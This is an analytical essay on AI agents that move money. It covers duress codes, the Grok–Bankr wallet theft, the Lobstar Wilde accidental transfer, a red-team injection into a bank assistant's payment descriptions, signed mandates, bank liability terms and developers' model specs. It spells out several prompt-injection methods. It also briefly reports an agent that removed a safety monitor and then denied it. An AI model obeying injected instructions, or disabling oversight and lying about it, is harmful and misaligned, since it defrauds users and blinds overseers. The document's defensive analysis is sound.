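An agent should not invent a covert response just because its owner sounds frightened. People send curt, badly typed instructions late at night for many reasons, and very few of them are being robbed. If the agent raises a silent alarm that its owner never agreed to, armed police could come to her door when she was only in a hurry. An agent that has doubts but no agreed plan can apply the ordinary rules for large payments.

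Even with an agreed phrase, people will make mistakes. FTC staff cited a warning that people with burglar alarms easily confuse the duress code with the ordinary one and think they have switched the alarm off, while armed police may be on their way. The owner should choose a phrase she would never use in ordinary business. The first alert could go to a friend, who would ring with a harmless question that has one agreed answer for "safe" and another for "in danger". As with the hijack code, the friend should treat silence as a call for help.

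### Whether the agent has to lie

An agent can keep a silent alarm secret without saying anything false. If it sends £500 and tells the robber that it has sent £500, its report is true. It doesn't tell him about the alarm, but he has no right to know. The owner knows about the alarm because she set it up.

An agent could respond to a duress code by saying it has sent £20,000 when it has sent nothing. Clark and Hengartner consider responses of this kind, such as a voting server that falsely reports being down. Few people would object to lying to an armed robber, but the owner reads the same message. If she used the code phrase deliberately, she knows the money was not sent. If she used it by accident, she will believe she has paid a supplier until the supplier complains. The lie misleads the agent's own principal whenever the alarm is false, and false alarms could easily outnumber real ones.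 She may also start checking every payment with her bank, because she can no longer trust the agent's reports.

The robber might ask the agent directly whether it has called anyone. An agent that knows about the alert could not truthfully say no, but it could reply that it does not discuss security settings in the chat. It would have to give that answer whenever anyone asked, because if it normally answered such questions, a sudden refusal would reveal the alert.

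An owner who fears a particular person, such as a violent former partner, may still want the agent to show a false confirmation. She can reasonably make that choice beforehand if she understands the risks. But the false message should appear only on her own screen, because the bank, the accountant and the supplier need to know what has actually happened to the money.

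## AI agents that were manipulated into sending money

A duress code works because a person is there to use it. In May 2026, a cryptocurrency wallet lost tokens worth about $174,000 because of a post by Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. Nobody with any right to the wallet had given an order, willingly or otherwise. Three months earlier, another AI agent had sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 after reading a hard-luck story. An attacker engineered the first loss, while the second was mostly an accident.

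### How a chatbot's post became a payment order

Bankr lets people trade and send cryptocurrency by writing to a bot in plain English. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. After the loss, Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that he also said nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.

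The rule works for an ordinary account because normally only its owner can post from it. But anyone on X can ask Grok a question in public, and Grok replies from its own account. A stranger can therefore have a good deal of influence over what Grok posts without logging in to its account.

The attacker began by giving Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token. By default the wallet could make only limited transfers, but the token let it send funds without manual approval, according to John in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*. CryptoSlate is more cautious about how much the token mattered, but its review also indicates that the token widened the wallet's privileges.

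Next, the attacker sent Grok a public message containing a disguised payment instruction and asked for a translation. Grok's reply put the instruction into plain English and tagged Bankr's bot. The bot treated this as an order from the account that controlled the wallet and sent 3 billion tokens of a minor cryptocurrency called DRB to the attacker's address. The attacker quickly sold them and deleted the X account. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000, and John gives $174,000 as their value at the moment of the transfer.

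Bankr's check of the sending account worked as designed, since the post did come from Grok's account. The attacker had not stolen a password or a key. Grok wrote the order itself, so the attacker did not need to impersonate anyone, as a thief who breaks into a business owner's account would.

No principal clearly authorized the payment. Under the agency rules described earlier, both actual and apparent authority must be based on something the principal said or did. Bankr created the wallet on its own initiative, and the published accounts include no instruction from xAI to treat Grok's posts as payment orders. Letting a chatbot answer strangers' questions hardly signals that its answers should trigger payments, even if, as Bankr could argue, a company is responsible for what its account posts.

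Bankr also had reason to be suspicious of messages from Grok. 0xDeployer said an earlier version of the bot ignored all of Grok's replies to stop one AI system from passing injected instructions to another. The developers left that block out when they rewrote the bot, and added a stricter one after the theft.

### How much came back

The best-supported figure for the share returned is 80%. 0xDeployer gave that figure and said the DRB community would discuss the rest. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some of the tokens as an informal "bug bounty", the reward companies pay people for reporting security flaws. The DRB Task Force, a group from that community, rejected Bankr's description of events. It said the attacker offered to return 80% only after members had obtained the attacker's personal details, and it called the incident theft.

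MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K* (2026) says instead that the wallet got everything back, converted into other cryptocurrencies. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says only that linked funds were "returned or converted". The 80% figure is more credible because it comes from the person running the service, who would have had good reason to announce a full recovery. It is unclear whether he meant 80% of the tokens or of their value, which could differ because the price crashed after the theft and then recovered.

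### The confused deputy

Bankr's bot was a confused deputy, because it used its power over the wallet on a stranger's behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about how the compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, overwrote a billing file.

Tymshare's engineers wanted the compiler to record which language features people used, so they gave it a licence to write to any file in its own directory, where the statistics file was. The billing file was in the same directory, so the licence covered it too. When a user chose the billing file to receive debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's licence and not the user's.

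Hardy concludes that the code that wrote the output was correct when the programmers wrote it and "became wrong" when somebody gave the compiler the extra licence. Similarly, Grok can harmlessly decode a puzzle for a stranger until someone connects its posts to a wallet and then expands what the wallet can do. Tymshare's engineers had granted the extra power themselves, but Grok's attacker apparently supplied it as a gift.

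Bankr's repair is incomplete for the same reason as a fix Hardy considered in the essay. He thought of making the compiler refuse to write to the billing file, but pointed out that the directory held other sensitive files. Similarly, blocking Grok does not protect Bankr from other automated accounts whose posts strangers can influence.

Hardy's solution was a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for one of his own files. He has no capability for the billing file, so he can't give the compiler one. The compiler therefore no longer combines a file name from one person with permission from another.

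A payment agent could work in much the same way. It would hold a separate permission for each supplier's known account, instead of a general power to pay any account number it reads. It then couldn't pay an invoice with new bank details until the owner created a new permission. The drawback is that the agent couldn't pay anyone new by itself. That would matter little to a small firm with regular suppliers, but Bankr's customers want to send money to whomever they like.

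### A $300 gift that became $450,000

Nik Pash, an OpenAI engineer, ran an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents. In February 2026 he gave the agent an X account and a wallet holding $50,000, and told it to be itself and have fun. A stranger created a cryptocurrency in its name and gave the agent 5% of the supply.

After reading a book by Georges Bataille about the need to squander wealth, the agent began giving money to people who begged in the replies to its posts. Each time, it would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of the Lobstar token, send it to the person and post a mocking remark. Then a stranger asked for about $320 in cryptocurrency (4 solana), saying that an uncle needed treatment for tetanus, and the agent sent all 52 million tokens in its wallet.

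Godbole (2026) treated the transfer as an accident in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, a report for the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk. Pash at first suspected a prompt injection, and he explains why he changed his mind in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, a post under his pen name, pashpashpash.

The agent's previous session had crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash had to start a new session, which wiped everything the agent had not saved to a file, so he told it to read its old conversations. It picked up the habit of giving to beggars from those conversations, but did not learn that it already owned 52 million tokens. When the stranger asked for help, the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance only afterwards, and mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought.

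Pash is the main witness, and he had a reason to tell a good story, because publicity increased trading in the token and the fees went to his agent's wallet. But his explanation fits the order of events. A hijacker who wanted everything in the agent's wallet would have had little reason to make it buy more tokens first. The size of the loss is less certain. John values what appears to be the same transfer at $250,000, and a new token can be hard to sell in bulk at its quoted price.

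The agent's decision to give and the amount it gave need separate explanations. A firm's payment agent should not send $300 to a stranger whose sad story nobody has checked. But Pash had let this agent do what it wanted with the money, knew about its gifts and found them amusing, so a $300 gift was probably within its actual authority. The stranger's story may not have made much difference, since the agent gave to beggars for amusement.

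But nobody had approved a gift of $450,000, and the agent had not intended to make one. More scepticism about the uncle would have prevented this loss, but only by luck, because the mistake was about the balance. The same routine would have sent everything to a beggar whose story was true.

Accidents of this kind may be more typical than thefts. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected public reports of incidents involving AI agents. Of the 72 incidents that did real-world harm, 62 had no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. The proportion without an attacker could be quite different for payments, because many of these agents deleted data rather than sending money, and some successful frauds never become public.

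Wang and colleagues also rebuilt incidents offline and tried adding a warning after each tool's output. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm, but most of the harm remained with a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard. For Lobstar Wilde, a useful warning would have been that most of the balance predated the purchase and that sending all of it would give away the agent's whole holding.

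### A test on a bank's assistant

In the third case, testers found a weakness before it caused any known harm. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (April 2026), Vissers and Van hamme describe how their security company, Blue41, tested the AI assistant in the app of Bunq, a European digital bank.

The testers sent two cents to a customer's account and wrote instructions for the assistant in the payment's description field. The customer only had to ask the assistant for her recent transactions to trigger the attack. The assistant fetched the list, which included the testers' instructions, and followed them, showing her a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

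The test did not make the assistant send money, but an injected instruction would have led it to deceive the customer. If she had typed her login details into a thief's page, the thief could have impersonated her to the bank. A phishing email has to get past a spam filter and comes from a stranger, while this message would have appeared inside the bank's own app and could have mentioned her real transactions.

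Bunq's assistant already had filters against malicious text. They missed this text because it resembled an ordinary payment description and became dangerous only when the model used it to write an answer. Blue41 recommends leaving out payment descriptions when a question doesn't require them, and stopping the assistant from freely producing links or asking for passwords. It also recommends monitoring the assistant's behaviour, a service it sells, but the first two measures are persuasive on their own. Blue41 says it checked the bank's repairs and they worked.

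In all three cases, a stranger had put something into the account without asking. The testers' two-cent payment included text, the gift to Grok's wallet added new powers, and the tokens sent to Lobstar Wilde greatly increased what it could lose. An agent's owner should decide beforehand what a deposit is allowed to change, though people seldom worry about incoming money.

### Which safeguards would have mattered

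A cap on the value of each payment, with a daily total to stop repeated requests, would have greatly reduced both losses without anyone having to judge whether a request was genuine. With a limit of $500, Lobstar Wilde could have kept making its small gifts, but the transfer of 52 million tokens would have failed. The cap has to cover everything in the wallet, because Pash had put in only $50,000 and the agent was able to give away several times that.

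Grok's wallet already had some restriction on transfers, but the attacker could apparently lift it by sending a membership token. The rule for changing a limit therefore has to be at least as strict as the limit. The owner should have to approve any increase, and nothing sent by anyone else should count as her approval.

A list of approved recipients would have stopped the theft from Grok's wallet, since the attacker's address would not have been on it. In a small test in *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), two Claude models operated a cryptocurrency wallet while reading material that contained planted instructions. Both ignored a forged invoice with a thief's address, but both proposed a deposit to a fake service, described in some documentation, for moving money between blockchains. A recipient list blocked the deposit. In a scripted version of the same attack, AI models acting as reviewers let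 it through. A reviewing model can be deceived by the same text as the first model, but a recipient list blocks any unlisted address regardless of the text. The test covered only 20 runs, but this reasoning doesn't depend on how often the models were fooled.

The list of approved recipients would have been a poor fit for Lobstar Wilde, because everyone who begged it for money was a new recipient. The list would have prevented the loss only by stopping the agent from giving gifts at all.

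Another advantage of caps and lists is that a program can check afterwards whether an agent obeyed them. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, propose that companies offering agents back such rules with a deposit and pay the user if the agent's records prove a breach. They contrast a ban on paying a particular account with a rule such as "never send money to people I don't like", which needs interpretation. A rule against paying people who are lying would also need interpretation.

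A second approval would almost certainly have saved Pash's tokens, provided the request showed him their value in dollars and not just the name of another person asking for money. When Wang and colleagues added user confirmation to their reconstructed incidents, the models they tested caused no harm. But there was nobody to approve payments from Grok's wallet. Sending the request to Grok's account would have been useless, because the attacker could have got Grok to post a confirmation as well. Bankr now lets account holders switch off payments triggered by replies on X, but this also requires an owner who will use the setting. A wallet with no person responsible for it should probably not be able to send money.

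Neither transfer was reversible, and most of the money from Grok's wallet came back only because people pressured the attacker. A 24-hour hold might have saved Pash, since people on X began alerting him soon after the transfer and he could have cancelled it. It would have helped Grok's wallet less. The payment was public and DRB holders had reason to object, but a hold works only if someone who notices the payment can also stop it.

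## Payments by AI agents: signed mandates and bank terms

Grok's wallet lost its tokens because a bot accepted a public post as a payment order. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, is stricter because it makes the account holder sign each permission with a key that nobody else has. In autumn 2026, several American banks stopped outside agents from moving customers' money, and some rewrote their terms so that customers bear the loss if an agent gets into an account anyway.

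### What the user signs

Google calls the signed permission a mandate. The signature is calculated from the document and a secret key that the user keeps on her phone or computer. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the document since.

Suppose a woman asks her agent to find running shoes and stays at the screen while it looks. In the protocol's first version, the purchase works like this:

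1. The agent finds a pair for $90. The shop's software lists the shoes, the price and the delivery terms in a cart and signs it, which commits the shop to that offer.
2. The cart appears on a screen that the agent does not control, such as her phone's own payment screen.
3. She reads it, unlocks her key with a fingerprint or passcode, and signs. The shop can check that she signed the same cart it offered.
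4. A separate payment mandate goes to the card network and her bank. It links the payment to the cart and shows that an agent took part and whether she was present. The bank can approve the payment, decline it or ask her for a further check.

If a user wants an agent to buy shoes while she is asleep, she first signs an intent mandate describing in plain language what she wants. The mandate can also name the exact products and the shops the agent may use, require that the goods be returnable, and require her to confirm the final cart. A shop that is unsure whether its offer matches the mandate can ask her to come back and confirm.

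Google's first published code had separate fields for most of these limits but not for a maximum price, so a limit of $100 had to go in the plain-language description. Google planned to add more fields. A program can easily check whether a shop is on a list, but somebody has to interpret a price limit such as "about $100, or a bit more if they're really good".

Every intent mandate has an expiry time, which the agent cannot extend because it is part of what the user signs. Cancelling a mandate early is harder, because the signature still passes verification after the user changes her mind, and the agent may already have shown the mandate to several shops. A shop that receives an unexpired mandate has good reason to think the agent still has authority. The user can tell the agent to stop, but if she no longer trusts it, she also needs to tell her bank or the company that holds her payment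 details to refuse the payment.

### What the signature proves

A valid mandate proves which terms somebody signed and which key they used. That is enough to stop a thief who has stolen the owner's password but not the phone that holds her key. It also makes prompt injection less dangerous. If the mandate names one shop and hidden text on a web page causes the agent to try to buy from another, a check against the mandate should reject the purchase.

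A customer's signature does not show why she signed. A fraudster can set up a fake shop with its own key and sign a cart for shoes that he will never send. The customer believes the shop is real and signs the cart too, so every signature passes verification. A robber can also force her to unlock her phone and sign. Mrs Philipp, who twice told Barclays by phone that she wanted her payments to go ahead, would presumably have signed mandates for them too.

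A mandate may weaken a victim's case, because the bank can produce a record of the payee and amount that she signed. Such a record is useful when a customer falsely denies a purchase. But a coerced signature looks the same as a willing one, so a bank that treats the mandate as proof of free consent will reject the claims of honest victims.

Mandates can still limit what a robber gets. If the agent's mandate only allows it to spend $100 at one shop by Friday, the robber has to make the owner sign a new one before he can take more. That signing is a natural point to apply the delays and second approvals described earlier. A protocol that puts a new $20,000 mandate into effect as soon as she signs it leaves no time for either.

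### What the card networks ask of an agent

Visa and Mastercard have concentrated on identifying the agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in 2025, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website with a key that Visa has on record. The shop looks up the key and checks that the signature is recent and was meant for its site. It can then tell an approved shopping agent from the many other programs that visit, some of which are malicious.

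Under Mastercard's Agent Pay, also from 2025, Mastercard must register and verify an agent before it can pay. The agent never handles the customer's card number and instead pays with a token, a substitute number tied to that agent and to the permission the customer has given it. A stolen token is much less useful to a thief than a stolen card number.

These checks would have helped Bankr, whose bot could not tell an account holder from a chatbot that strangers could influence. They help less when a registered agent has read a forged invoice, because the agent's identity is genuine.

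Asking the owner to approve each purchase will also become impractical for some payments. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* describes Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, which is meant for agents that buy services from each other. Mastercard's chief product officer, Jorn Lambert, expects such payments to be tiny, fast and very numerous. An owner can't individually approve thousands of purchases worth a fraction of a cent each, so she has to protect herself by setting a total budget and choosing which sellers to allow.

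*Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a coalition of global banks thinks shopping agents could expose card details and outpace consumer protections. To reassure customers, American Express made a liability commitment in April 2026 that covers purchases initiated by agents.

### American banks close the door

Over about a week in October 2026, big American banks decided that outside agents could view customers' accounts but not move money on their own. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four banks now block a customer's agent if it uses her login.

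*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase announced its block during a call about its quarterly results. The bank warned of potentially thousands of "rogue agents" and said it would block outside agents until it had built its own tools to protect customers. Bank of America is limiting agents while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions. Its customers can still share account information, but not the power to make payments, through certain open banking providers, which fetch data with the customer's permission.

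A ban on AI agents is hard to enforce when they log in with the customer's own password. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have already found agents inside customers' accounts. Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026) quotes an Axios report that some of these agents tried to do things their users did not seem to have asked for. Axios did not name its sources, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

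JPMorgan Chase had earlier set disclosure rules for agents in its website's *Terms of use*, which require an agent to identify itself at all times, label its traffic and truthfully answer any question about whether it is human. These rules are sensible because a bank that knows it is dealing with software can set lower limits or ask the customer to confirm. But they only work if the agent complies, which a thief's software will not do.

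### Who the contracts hold responsible

The clearest attempt to put losses on customers is in the online user agreement that Citi (2026) updated in November. In a new section, Citi warns customers not to let third-party AI agents use their accounts. If a customer does, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised by her, even if it conflicts with her instructions.

Citi's agreement also covers credentials that are "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed". Suppose a customer gives her password to a budgeting agent, and criminals steal it from the company that runs the agent. If they use it to take $2,000, the agreement treats that transfer as hers too. Citi disclaims any responsibility to investigate whether the agent, or anyone else who has the password, had authority to act.

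None of this applies to AI tools that Citi provides through its website or app. Citi has a reasonable case for treating its own tools differently, because it can test them, limit what they do and read their records, while it may know nothing about an outside agent. But the exemption gives Citi's tools a commercial advantage unrelated to how well they work. If a Citi tool makes a mistake, the customer keeps whatever rights she already had, but the exemption doesn't guarantee her a refund.

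Wells Fargo uses milder language in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). Under the update, from 24 November the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. It can also block particular tools. Customers accepted the change by continuing to use online banking.

The same notice makes a customer responsible for what people she lets into her account do there, including through Wells Fargo's own AI tools. If she gives her brother access and he uses the bank's assistant to send himself $500, she is responsible. This follows from an older rule in Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026). The version that took effect in May treated whatever a delegate did as authorised by the customer, even if she "did not want or intend" it, and made her solely responsible unless the law prohibited it. The bank's terms now treat an AI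 agent in much the same way as a human delegate.

JPMorgan's website terms likewise make users responsible when an agent misunderstands them, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, but they do not go as far as Citi's clause on leaked passwords.

Robinhood, an investment app, allows AI agents but limits the damage they can do. Its agentic accounts keep the agent's money separate from the customer's other funds, and the customer can set hard spending limits and shut the agent off with one tap. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* also quotes Robinhood's terms, under which the customer assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent".

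Putting the risk on the customer is easier to defend when she can decide beforehand how much to risk. A Robinhood customer who puts $300 in the agent's account can lose about $300, but a Citi customer who gives an agent her password exposes every account the password opens.

### Why banks want agents out

The banks' safety argument is serious. A bank cannot inspect an outside agent or know what its owner told it, and a single flaw in a popular agent could affect many customers on the same day. Nobody has settled who pays when that happens. Bank of America also worries that consumers may be unable to trace money an agent has moved.

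Banks have another reason to keep agents out, because agents might be good at finding better interest rates. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that AI assistants could move spare cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. The average American checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

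The safety concerns may still be valid, but this is a reason to ask whether a narrower rule would address them. A bank worried about fraud could let an agent move money between accounts in the customer's own name and require her approval for payments to anyone new. This rule would stop most thefts and still let her earn 4% on her savings. Regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, according to Albu, and may also worry about a sudden loss of cheap deposits, which banks use to fund lending.

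### Is an AI agent a person?

Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorized electronic transfers, regardless of the bank's terms. The main exception is for transfers made by someone the consumer has given access to the account, such as a flatmate who borrows a debit card to withdraw $100 and takes $400.

Banks think this exception covers AI agents. The Consumer Bankers Association, whose members include the largest American bank holding companies, argues that a customer who gives a card or login to "another person" may be liable for transactions she never intended. Her protection may therefore not apply when she uses an agent.

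The argument depends on the definitions of "access device" and "person." The first is easy to satisfy because it covers any card, code or other means of getting into an account that a consumer can use to make transfers. Wells Fargo's May agreement expressly includes a username and password. The definition of "person" is harder to satisfy because Regulation ERestricts it to human beings and organizations, and an AI agent is neither.

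A bank can reply that the customer gave her login to the company that runs the agent. That company is an organization, so it can be the "person" in the rule. This argument works reasonably well for an agent that runs on a technology company's servers, but not for open-source software that a customer runs on her own laptop, because she hasn't given her login to anyone.

But the laptop owner may not get her money back either. If she successfully argues that software is not a person, her agent may count as only a tool, like a web browser. She would then have initiated the transfer herself, so it would not count as unauthorized.

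The answer therefore seems to depend on what went wrong. Suppose she tells the agent to pay a $200 electricity bill and it pays $2,000 by mistake. No thief is involved, and the bank followed the instruction it received. She would probably have to recover the excess from the electricity company or the agent's developer, however a court classifies the software.

Her position is much better if criminals steal her password from the agent's developer. The criminals are people, they had no authority, and she never gave them the password. If a robber had taken the card from the flatmate in the street, few people would say that the customer had given it to the robber. Citi's clause on leaked credentials covers this case, and the clause looks weakest here.

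Prompt injection is the most difficult case. Suppose a criminal emails a bank customer hidden instructions to send him $2,000, and her AI agent reads and follows them. She can argue that the criminal initiated the transfer through her agent. The bank can answer that he never had her login, and that the software she gave it to made the payment. The CFPB's guidance on customers tricked into sharing a login may not help her, because the criminal used her login without ever obtaining it.

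Her argument seems better in that the rule is meant to protect consumers from thieves they did not choose to trust, and she did not choose to trust this one. But the bank's reading is closer to the literal facts, and a court might prefer it. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

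### Whether a contract can settle it

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, on which Regulation E is based, does not let consumers waive their rights under it by contract. It also requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. Citi therefore cannot make a theft count as an authorized transfer by saying so in its terms.

Citi might say that its clause waives nothing and only describes what the customer authorized by sharing her password. That is plausible for payments her agent makes, but hardly plausible for payments made by a stranger with a leaked password. Citi qualifies her responsibility for an agent's errors with a reference to "applicable law", but the sentence about leaked credentials has no qualification. The disclaimer of any duty to investigate has a similar problem, because Regulation E requires a bank to investigate when a consumer reports an unauthorized transfer.

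An unenforceable clause can still save a bank money, because a customer who loses $2,000 may read in the terms that she authorized the transfer, believe it and never file a claim. Regulators therefore have good reason to review the wording before anyone sues, and some have begun to. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported new scrutiny of banks' liability policies for agents. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is one state examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

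The case for protecting customers is strongest for thefts that the bank could have noticed, such as a first payment of $5,000 to a new account in the middle of the night. If the bank can pass every such loss to the customer, it has less reason to stop the payment. The banks' best answer is that the agent's developer can often prevent the error more easily than the bank or the customer can. The developer chose how the agent treats text in emails and where it stores passwords, but the bank has no contract with the developer. Requiring the bank to refund the customer, and then letting it recover the money from a careless developer, would protect the customer and still hold the developer responsible.

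Different rules apply when a shopper gives her agent a credit card. Federal law caps her liability for unauthorized use at $50, but use by someone with apparent authority does not count as unauthorized. A shop that sees a registered agent with a valid token will usually have good reason to think the cardholder sent the agent. Card networks' efforts to make agents recognisable could therefore make it harder for her to dispute an agent's purchases as unauthorized, unless the networks promise their own protection.

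Businesses are worse off because Regulation E does not cover their accounts. Under Citi's agreement, a business accepts responsibility when employees or outsiders use its login without authorization. Signed mandates might not help businesses much. If a firm and its bank agree to use them as their security procedure, a thief who gets the signing key could bind the firm to orders it never gave, just as a thief with its password and security code can now.

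### The British gap

In Britain, two refund rules were written for human mistakes, and an agent's mistake may be covered by neither. In the earlier example, a small firm's agent pays £840 to a thief because of a forged invoice. The reimbursement scheme would normally have covered the owner if she had believed the invoice and paid it herself, provided her firm was small enough. The rule on unauthorised payments would normally have covered her if a thief had broken into her account and sent the money.

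But the agent accepted the invoice as genuine and the owner never saw it, so it is hard to say that anyone "manipulated, deceived or persuaded" her into paying. No thief used her account either. She gave the agent permission to pay invoices, and her bank can argue that this permission covered the £840. On that view, the payment was authorised and no person was deceived, so she gets nothing under either rule.

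Her claim may depend on whether she allowed the agent only to pay verified accounts or let it choose recipients, a distinction the RUSI commentary makes. She can argue that the payment was unauthorised if she allowed only the first, but the bank has the better argument if she let the agent decide whom to pay. Many owners will have clicked "allow payments" without thinking about the difference, and it would be harsh to let £840 depend on it.

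She could also argue that deceiving her agent amounts to deceiving her, just as people accept that a fraudster who fools a firm's bookkeeper has defrauded the firm. English criminal law treats machines similarly. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system designed to respond without human involvement, so the thief who sent the invoice could be guilty of fraud even if only software read it. It would be odd if he had committed fraud but the firm was not a victim of it. Still, the refund scheme has its own definition, which a bank could fairly point out describes a victim who was fooled.

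The scheme's reason for charging the receiving bank half of each refund applies equally whether the thief fooled a person or a program. But extending the scheme to deceived agents would make banks pay for badly designed software they did not choose. This objection is stronger than the usual one about careless customers, because an agent that falls for one forged invoice may fall for many more. A cap on claims for each agent, or a right to recover money from its developer, would deal with faulty software better than leaving the firm with the loss.

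Britain already has a version of that right. Licensed payment initiation services can order payments from a customer's bank account with her permission. If one of them is responsible for an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer and then claims the money from the service. A customer therefore has a clearer route to a refund if her agent pays through a licensed service than if it logs in with her password. Letting the agent use her password may also lead the bank to accuse her of gross negligence with her security details. The refund through a licensed service still depends on the payment being unauthorised.

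An owner can reduce the uncertainty by stating in writing, when she sets up the agent, that it may pay suppliers only at account numbers she has approved. If her bank's systems can enforce that limit, the £840 will not leave the account. If they cannot, she at least has a dated record that she never agreed to pay a stranger.

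## Developers' rules for models and tests of how models behave

Whether an AI agent sends money to a thief depends partly on how the developer of its underlying model trained it to treat instructions. Contracts and refund rules determine who pays afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents on how their models should treat instructions. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first.

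These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Who may instruct the model

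Anthropic's constitution gives Claude three principals: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but operators can't take away certain protections from users. For example, a software company that sells a bookkeeping agent built on Claude can restrict the agent to invoices, but it can't turn the agent against the small-business owner who uses it. Whatever the company's instructions, Claude should also direct a user to emergency services if someone's life is at risk.

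OpenAI has a similar arrangement. It sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave every instruction a level of authority. Root rules, which nobody could override, came first, followed by instructions from OpenAI's system messages, then from developers, then from users, and finally guidelines, which were the easiest to override. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this chain of command essentially unchanged.

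The companies rank instructions by source because language models do not naturally do so. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), a team at OpenAI, argued that models were easy to hijack because they often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. To fix this, they generated training examples in which instructions of different rank conflict, and taught the model to ignore the lower-ranked one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes the levels of authority as a way to resolve conflicts.

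A big practical advantage of ranking is that the agent doesn't have to decide whether a stranger is sincere. If an invoice contains a request to forward the firm's customer list, the agent can ignore the request, however plausible the reason given, because a supplier has no right to make it.

### Instructions inside documents and tool results

Both companies want their models to treat instructions in documents, web pages and tool results as information. If a user shows Claude an email that contains instructions, Claude should not simply carry them out, but should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to do what the user asked. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, quoted passages, attachments and tool outputs had no authority by default, but a user could give them some, for example by telling the model to follow the steps in an attached file.

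This deals with the hidden command in the £840 invoice, but it helps less with an invoice that simply states new bank details, because those details are not a command. The owner has told the agent to pay the supplier, and the agent uses the account number on the invoice. The agent is right to treat the number as information, but it still has to find out whether that information is true.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German summary of the changes to the Model Spec, describes a very similar example from the revised version, in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. The example belongs to a new section on context, under which the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when the action would be costly.

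OpenAI's answer is surely right, but the case is easy. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. Nearly everyone who knows about invoice fraud would stop if the account number had changed. A more useful example would show what the agent should do if the owner replies, "Yes, I know, he emailed me about it. Pay him now." She may have checked with the supplier, or the thief may have deceived her too.

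Two other rules in the new text matter for payments. According to KIberblick, the model should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. So if a robber forces an owner to approve a payment to his account, the agent should not add him to her usual payees or pay his next request without asking her. Mowshowitz notes a rule against getting around a restriction by delegating the task, so an agent that may not pay new accounts can't ask a second agent to pay them.

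OpenAI also puts some protection outside the main model. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Dots, always-on personal agents that go through a separate check before they act and follow custom rules that the user sets. The separate check adds more protection if it uses information beyond the forged invoice, such as the firm's own records.

### Unverified claims of authority

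Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it, and under Anthropic's constitution it should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If a user's message includes text that is supposedly from the operator, Claude should normally trust that text no more than it trusts the user. It can be less wary when the text is a request to be more careful, since it would usually accept that request from the user anyway.

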